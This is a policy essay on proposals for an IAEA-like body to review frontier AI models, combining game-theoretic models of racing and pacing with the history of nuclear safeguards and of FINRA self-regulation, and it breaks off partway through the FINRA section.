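# An IAEA for frontier AI: proposals for a shared review body and how they divide the cost of slowing down

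## Why a developer rarely slows down alone, and what a shared reviewer changes

Several governments, company heads and researchers have proposed a single institution to check the most capable AI models, and every developer of such models would be accountable to it. Under some proposals, it would examine each finished model during a set period before release (pre-release review). Under others, it would also monitor training and could slow the whole field. The institution is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

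Some of the proposals come from inside the industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). That month 1,171 employees of frontier developers (companies or state projects that build models at or near the highest capability reached so far) signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace by mid-September.

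In theory, any frontier AI developer could slow down at any time, as ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Developers' reasons for wanting a shared review body first depend on what they would lose by slowing down and how much of that loss their rivals control.

### What slowing down costs

A developer earns nothing from a model during a three-month wait for review. Losing that revenue would be awkward now for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both been heading for stock market listings of possibly record size, ABC News reported. OpenAI has put its own listing off for this year.

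A developer that slows down alone also loses position. Customers and researchers who move to a rival may not come back, and the developer's lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach its present capability, shrinks. The economist Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. On these figures, a leader can halt for only 12 months before a follower that runs six months behind draws level. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that flow dries up as the gap closes.

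Testing costs money and staff time. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lists independent validation, removing sensitive details and coordination among the costs of reporting a dangerous capability. Advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a warning that a model can break into widely used software also suggests to a competitor that the model's developer is ahead. In Ding's model, the competitor sometimes speeds up in response, so laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often. Adding a confidential reporting channel alongside the public one makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. These results are theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

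Slowing down also delays AI's potential benefits to the public. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but presents the opposing argument that if well-behaved AI can cure diseases and speed up growth, it is better to have it sooner, all else being equal.

These costs change in different ways when a rival also slows down. Testing costs about the same. If the rival waits just as long, the developer loses almost no position and almost no revenue from customers switching. The public, however, loses more when every developer holds back, because no rival is supplying something similar in the meantime. A shared delay therefore spares the careful developer but shifts some of the cost to the public, and whether this is a good trade depends on how much danger the delay removes. Every proposal for shared review has a burden-sharing rule, stated or implied, that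 determines how the costs of review and delay are divided among developers and countries.

### A two-developer example

Suppose developers A and B each have a finished model, and each can either hold it for review or race ahead without review. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
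| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by holding and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere promise from B does not help, because the more certain A is that B will hold, the more certain A is of getting 5 by racing.

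Suppose a shared reviewer imposes a penalty of 3 on any developer that races. Racing against a rival that holds now brings 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 4 from holding. Racing against a rival that races brings 2 − 3 = −1, which is less than the 0 from holding. Holding is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both hold and neither is penalized. For this to work, the expected penalty has to exceed 2. If the reviewer catches only half of those who race, the expected penalty is 1.5, and A will still race if B does.

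The result changes if, in the table without a penalty, a developer that races alone gets 3 instead of 5. A then does better to hold if B holds (4 against 3), but still does better to race if B races (2 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold. If A puts that chance at p, holding is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding is better when p is above two thirds. Reliable knowledge of B's conduct can make A that confident, and then no penalty is needed. If racing alone still gave 5, A would do better to race however confident it was that B would hold.

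The prize is most likely to come down if the winner shares in a danger created by the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats loss of control over a superintelligent system as a threat to the developer and its rival alike, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. With the invented numbers, that risk is not enough by itself. If disaster leaves a developer with nothing, a 15% chance of it cuts the prize from 5 to 4.25, which is still above 4, and it takes a 40% chance to cut it to 3. If the developer scores disaster at about −8, a 15% chance is enough to cut the prize to about 3. A company that can lose no more than its own business and a government that answers for a population may therefore face different games over the same technology.

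Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar change in their own payoff table for two states. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because racing is so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because being first may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true, because a state still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further gains from cooperation that they go on to argue for.

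*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives both situations from a single model of two firms. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, each firm keeps developing whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### Three jobs of a review body

A review body is an institution outside any one developer that checks frontier models or their training against common rules. In the example, it can inform rivals about each other, set a common rule, and punish breaches.

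With the prize at 3, it may be enough for the body to find out whether B is really holding and inform A. Outside checking that a party is keeping its promise is called verification. Some company heads talk as if they were in this position, though saying so doesn't commit them to anything. Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

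The information also has to arrive quickly. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops is exposed until its rival notices, because the rival's technology keeps improving and the danger keeps accumulating. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which cannot happen when each firm immediately sees what the other does. But faster detection does not always help. When firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped, which undoes an agreement to stop together until detection becomes faster still. In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their internal capabilities until deployment. The longer those capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. This is a reason for a reviewer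 to examine models still inside the company, not only those about to be released.

A and B have to agree on what counts as holding, though, before anyone can report on B's conduct. They have to decide, for example, whether a developer that has stopped releasing models but is still training a larger one is holding or racing. Somebody also has to decide which models the rule covers, which tests to run on them and how long to hold them back. A common rule matters even when nobody wants to cheat. With the prize at 3, both holding and both racing are stable, and a rule with a set date gives each developer a reason to expect the other to hold.

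When the prize is 5, deterring a breach requires a penalty. This could be a fine, a ban on release, or the rival's return to racing. If the numbers in the table are monthly results, a developer that cheats gains 1 in every month before discovery (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every month afterwards, when both are racing (2 instead of 4). Cheating is then worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than twice as long as the contest continues after discovery. A body with no power to punish could therefore deter cheating by reporting it promptly, provided that the cheat's head start is not already decisive.

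Gan bases his account of a pause between two countries on this kind of threat. The countries can cooperate as long as the cost of enough monitoring to deter a secret advance doesn't exceed what each gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so cheating takes less and less time and deterring it takes more and more monitoring. In his example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

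### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, gives a reason for caution about informing rivals. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

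Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε of risk in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A larger µ lowers it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

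The probability of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a probability of zero in that case, 1/3 when each team knows only its own capability, and 5/12 when every team knows every capability. A team that has learned it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and if that lead is small, the team drops almost all precautions. Private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. With µ and e both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 7/9 when each team knows only its own capability and 2/3 when all capabilities are public.

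This may be only a limited objection to a review body, because much of the effect comes from assuming that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest in which a higher score only makes victory more likely. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut corners. In this model, public information is less risky than private information except where a small lead nearly decides the outcome.

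The 2013 model is also static. Each team picks its safety level once and cannot watch what the others do and respond, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the model does not address observability. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

The information in the model is about capability, meaning how strong a rival is, but developers in the two-developer example need information about conduct. A review body could provide that by confirming that B has submitted its AI model and is waiting. Publishing B's test scores would instead reveal its capability, which could make the race worse when developers are close together.

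### Limits of the example

With more than two developers, it is harder for each to be confident that all the others will wait. If the prize is still 3 and A has four rivals, a single one of them racing may be enough to leave a waiting A with 0. In that case, if each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is about 66%, just under the two thirds that A needs. In the 2013 model without information, going from two teams to five at e = 1 and µ = 2 raises the probability of disaster from zero to 60%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

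The example also treats A and B as equals. In practice, a hold of equal length keeps their ranking fixed, which suits the leader better than the follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up, and only the leader pauses. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Stafford and Trager drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that a leader with a wide enough margin gains by giving the laggard part of its technology in return for dropping out of the race. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may delay to learn from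 their rivals' experiments, so the one that waits doesn't always end up with 0.

A and B may both slow down while an outsider, C, does not. Gan examines domestic rules that slow a leading country while a foreign follower keeps racing. Two of these rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag for the models used in research, lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's. Both delay the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

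Finally, the table assumes that both developers assign the same values to the outcomes. "Even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe," as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it. Suppose A thinks the danger is small and values the prize at 5, while B thinks the danger is large and values the prize at 3. A races whatever B does. B would hold if A did, but it expects A to race, so it races too. Accurate reports about A's conduct would only confirm to B that A is racing. Stopping the race would take either a penalty or evidence that changes A's mind about the danger.

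## Nuclear safeguards: how the IAEA inspects and who carries the cost

The first plan for international control of nuclear technology did not rely on inspection. In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries would keep only safer work, such as research with small reactors. The committee reasoned that an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to work out whether a lawful activity had an unlawful purpose. If only the authority could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, any national mine or enrichment plant would be a violation in itself. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.)

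The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before controls began, and to keep the veto. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent.

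Much of the dispute was over who would bear the risk during the transition. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened their territory to inspectors, whereas the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before they could check on anyone. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in 1953 in a much weaker form, and the IAEA's founding Statute took effect in July 1957. The new agency owned no mines or enrichment plants. It could inspect a project only if it had helped to supply it or if the states concerned asked for inspection. It also promoted nuclear energy, as it still does. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that, at the agency's first headquarters in Vienna's Grand Hotel, the way to the department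 for safeguards (the accounting, inspection and monitoring of nuclear material) led through the laundry room.

### The treaty bargain

Safeguards became a worldwide system through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

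The non-weapon states promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment, materials and know-how. All parties also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to others. They kept their arsenals, with no deadline for giving them up, and the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors, even to their civilian plants. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

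The treaty suited the states that were ahead, as a hold of equal length does in the two-developer example. The other states still had a reason to sign. A country that might have built a bomb only because it feared its neighbour would build one benefited from reliable information that the neighbour was not building one.

### An inspection cycle

Each non-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement is meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors have no power to physically stop a diversion.

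The cycle begins when the state declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. Plant operators then record what comes in and goes out, and the state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end.

Next comes material accounting, which resembles the stocktaking of a warehouse. About once a year the operator measures everything on site and compares the result with the books:

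missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 430 kg left. If the count finds 427 kg, the missing 3 kg may only reflect measurement error. If the standard error of the whole calculation is 2 kg, a 3 kg gap is unremarkable, but an 8 kg gap would be four standard errors and very hard to attribute to measurement error.

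Material accounting becomes less effective as plants get larger. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Safeguards are still based on accounting because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. People disagree about whether AI development depends on anything comparable.

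The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between counts. After measuring a container's contents, an inspector closes it with a seal that shows any tampering, and at the next visit checks the seal instead of measuring again. Cameras watch places such as spent-fuel ponds, where moving a heavy fuel assembly takes time and equipment. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and has to measure again.

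Inspectors then visit to compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count items, take samples for laboratory analysis and service their equipment. For a routine inspection they normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agreements also allow some unannounced visits. A state may object to individual inspectors. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 such field activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

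At the end of each year, the agency draws conclusions about the states where it applies safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that it could reach a conclusion for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 had old versions of a protocol that exempts countries with very little nuclear material from most inspection. The agency offered a stricter version in 2005 and, after waiting two decades for states to adopt it, stopped drawing conclusions for those that kept the old one.

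If the inspectors find a breach, or cannot rule one out, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to fix the problem. It can also find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges. But only the Security Council can impose sanctions binding on all UN members, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

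### How much material, and how fast

The agency can't investigate every missing gram, so it plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone could conceivably make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that this differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a diversion somewhat below the threshold could still be enough for a weapon.

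The second consideration is how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon component. Plutonium metal is nearly ready for use, but spent fuel is intensely radioactive and its plutonium must first be chemically separated. The estimates in the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lead to the following goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make a weapon component | Goal for detecting a diversion |
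|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in pure compounds, such as oxides | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in spent fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A store holding more than 8 kg of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, and a spent-fuel pond needs one about every three months. A plant that handles only low-enriched uranium needs just its annual stocktaking and any interim visits the agency adds.

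The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state already has the secret workshops it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Even so, the table's first row leaves a gap, because a state that took finished metal the day after an inspection could have a weapon component ready about three weeks before the next monthly check.

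### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its declared material about twice a year, and in November 1990 they found all of it in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Iraqi engineers had been separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets and were also working on centrifuges. The United States had used the electromagnetic method in the 1940s and later abandoned it. Some of the Iraqi work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the IAEA had been inspecting.

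The accounts were correct for what Iraq had declared, but the inspectors had hardly any means of looking for anything undeclared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, but the war interrupted it. Iraq's case therefore involved both of the system's weak points, undeclared sites and the interval between inspections.

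The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. Each state can choose whether to add it to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, production of centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may reveal enrichment that took place years earlier.

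The protocol allows the agency to draw conclusions about undeclared as well as declared nuclear material. According to *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of those, fewer than half of the 182, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, its conclusion covered only declared material because it was still checking for undeclared material. Its conclusions for 31 states without a protocol were also limited to declared material.

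A state that earns the broader conclusion can also benefit from its extra openness. A secret plant to process diverted material is less likely to exist there, so the agency may accept longer detection times and carry out fewer routine inspections.

### What happens after a violation

The next stage comes when the agency has found something wrong and others have to act, as happened with North Korea. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of samples from its reprocessing plant suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold reprocessing waste, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

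Detection had worked within a few months. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. After that deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 but have been out of the country since 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists staying ready to go back "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

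Iran's case followed a different sequence and was still open in late 2026. The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the sanctions came back in 2025.

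In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The next day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. More nuclear sites were attacked in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspectors have returned to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, but not to the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access to those sites "materially impossible" because of the strikes, the Arms Control Association reports, while Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November the four Western powers pressing Iran replied that there was no technical obstacle, citing the director general, Rafael Grossi, according to Murphy's *West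 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

The agency is most worried about Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had not verified the stock for 17 months. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

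On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later a US proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Russia argued that the Council's resolution on the 2015 deal had expired and that nothing was left to monitor. China blamed the impasse on the US withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations. Meanwhile, members of Iran's parliament put forward a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Iranian lawmakers push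 for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV.

The agency took the same formal step in 2006 and 2026, with very different results, because Russia and China had changed their position. In the terms of the two-developer example, the expected penalty for a breach depends on the violator's alliances, and it is small for a state with an ally among the five permanent members of the Security Council. Safeguards did give other countries a warning, because inspectors were still measuring Iran's uranium while it was enriching to 60%. Two of those countries then bombed Iran, acting outside the safeguards system, and the agency could no longer track the uranium.

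### Who pays the agency

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Nuclear verification accounts for €171.4 million, or 39% of operating spending. That is an average of about €130,000 for each of some 1,300 locations.

The secretariat had proposed a budget that kept pace with inflation. Member states agreed only to match the previous year's figure in euros, which left the plan 3.8% a year short. The G-77 (2026), the developing countries' group at the UN, pointed out that the draft for 2027 would withhold the price adjustment for a second year. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing.

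The IAEA splits its regular budget into a safeguards part, about €172.4 million for 2026, and a part for everything else. Each member has a base rate that follows its share of the UN budget, which depends mostly on national income. For the safeguards part, the agency sorts its 180 members into three groups. Under the 2026 scale, 26 states pay their full base rate, 122 mostly poorer states pay less, and the other 32 cover the rest.

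Suppose, for example, that the base rates of the first group add up to 10% of the total, those of the second to 20% and those of the third to 70%. If the second group pays half its rate, it contributes 10%, and the third group must contribute 80% instead of 70%. Each member of the third group then pays a seventh more than its base rate.

The formula for contributions does not include the number of reactors a country runs. A rich country without nuclear power therefore helps pay for inspections of its neighbours' plants, on the theory that it benefits from the inspections. Operators bear the cost of keeping the detailed accounts, halting work for stocktaking and providing staff to escort inspectors. The agency reimburses them only for extraordinary expenses incurred at its request.

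The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, but neither has any treaty obligation to admit inspectors. The intrusion therefore falls mostly on countries other than the main funders, which gives the funders considerable power over the inspectors who visit those countries.

Both have increasingly failed to pay on time, as John Carlson and John Tilemann complain in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, 2026). In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* noted that arrears had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment.

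The only sanction for a late payer is losing its vote once it is more than two years behind. In September, one of the 35 Board members could not vote on Iran because it was behind on its payments. Carlson and Tilemann, one a safeguards specialist and the other a former chief of staff at the agency, think the sanction has been enough to prevent long defaults, but not the damage from late payment. They call the biggest contributors' delays bullying. The agency has also come to depend on voluntary contributions as its regular budget has stagnated, and Carlson and Tilemann warn that a government that pays for a particular programme may gain too much influence over what the agency does.

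### Industrial secrets and the voluntary offers

When governments were negotiating the treaty, industry worried more that inspections would put it at a competitive disadvantage than about their expense. By the mid-1960s West Germany and Japan had ambitious civilian nuclear programmes, and West German companies were starting to sell reactors abroad. Companies in both countries would have to admit foreign inspectors to every plant, while their American and British competitors would not. An inspector might take home the design of a new fuel process or a centrifuge. Stocktaking would interrupt production, and customers might prefer suppliers whose factories were not inspected.

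These complaints came from allies with no declared wish to build weapons, and they concerned competitive position. If every manufacturer had faced the same inspections, they would have been only a nuisance. But the treaty exempted manufacturers in the leading states, so the others saw the inspections as a handicap in trade.

Negotiators answered partly by limiting what inspectors could see. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany designed a system of instruments to track the flow of material at a few "strategic points", so that inspectors would not need to wander through the plant. The treaty's preamble endorsed the idea. Under the model safeguards agreement that followed, inspectors on routine visits can go only to those agreed points, the agency must protect commercial secrets, and a state can show especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna.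 The members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, also kept their own regional inspectorate, which shares the work with the IAEA.

That concession helped states accept the treaty, but it also made inspections easier to evade. At Tuwaitha, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared buildings, so they had little chance of finding out what was happening nearby. The Additional Protocol reversed part of the concession in 1997, though it still lets a state cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route to protect trade secrets.

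The other answer was for nuclear-armed states to accept some inspection voluntarily. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that once safeguards under the treaty applied to others, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and France, the Soviet Union and China eventually made their own. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. These voluntary offers helped persuade both countries to join by removing the argument that an American reactor builder would be entitled to operate without inspection, though both also held out for acceptable inspection rules.

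In practice the offers place little burden on the weapon states. The American agreement came into force only in 1980. A weapon state chooses which facilities to list and can later remove them, and the agency selects a few of those listed to inspect. The agency's annual conclusion for these five countries covers only the material at the selected facilities. It has little reason to select more, because each visit uses money from the same frozen budget, and it would learn little from catching a diversion of civilian plutonium in a country that already has a legal arsenal.

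## Industry policing itself under supervision: FINRA and INPO

The IAEA inspects sovereign states, which can pay late, refuse entry or leave. A body that inspects companies inside one country can rely on that country's government to back it up. In two American industries, the companies pay for their own inspectors and a federal agency has final authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers, and Hassabis modeled his AI standards body on it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations.

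FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. INPO also calls its work self-regulation, but no statute gives it any powers.

### How joining FINRA became compulsory

American brokers had their own rules long before the government regulated them. *Eugene H. Kim v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces this history to 1790, when merchants in a Philadelphia coffee house founded the country's first stock exchange. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the exchanges, but thousands of dealers who traded outside them remained largely unsupervised. In the Maloney Act of 1938, Congress allowed those dealers to form associations that would write and enforce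 rules under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year.

Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act gave dealers a commercial reason to join. An association could bar its members from offering outsiders better prices than the general public got, so a dealer that stayed out lost the trade discount. From the mid-1960s the SEC supervised the remaining outsiders directly. In 1983 Congress ended that option and required almost every broker dealing with the public to join an association.

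NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Firms that belonged to both no longer had to answer to two sets of examiners, but small firms lost some of their power. Previously each firm had one vote in board elections, whatever its size. The new by-laws reserved seats for small, medium and large firms, with each group electing its own. NASD's members had to approve the change, and each received a one-off payment of $35,000 as its share of the expected savings.

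### One rule from draft to fine

FINRA's "best execution" rule requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to get its customer the most favourable price available. FINRA published a draft for comment in December 2008 and filed a revised text with the SEC in 2011. The SEC also invited comments, and approved the rule that December. The rule took effect in May 2012, almost three and a half years after the first draft, although it largely carried over a duty that NASD had long imposed.

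The SEC must approve every FINRA rule, with limited exceptions, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). One exception is fee changes, which can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them.

The best-execution rule requires a broker that does not check each order to review the quality of its trades at least once a quarter. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports that the online broker Tastytrade will pay $850,000 to settle FINRA's claims that it failed to review its customers' share orders properly. Most cases end in a settlement like this. When a firm contests the charges, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry decides the case. The firm can then appeal to a council within FINRA, to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

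The figures below come from the budget summary and from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

| FINRA | 2025, unless stated |
|---|---|
| Member firms | about 3,200 |
| Registered people at those firms | about 630,000 |
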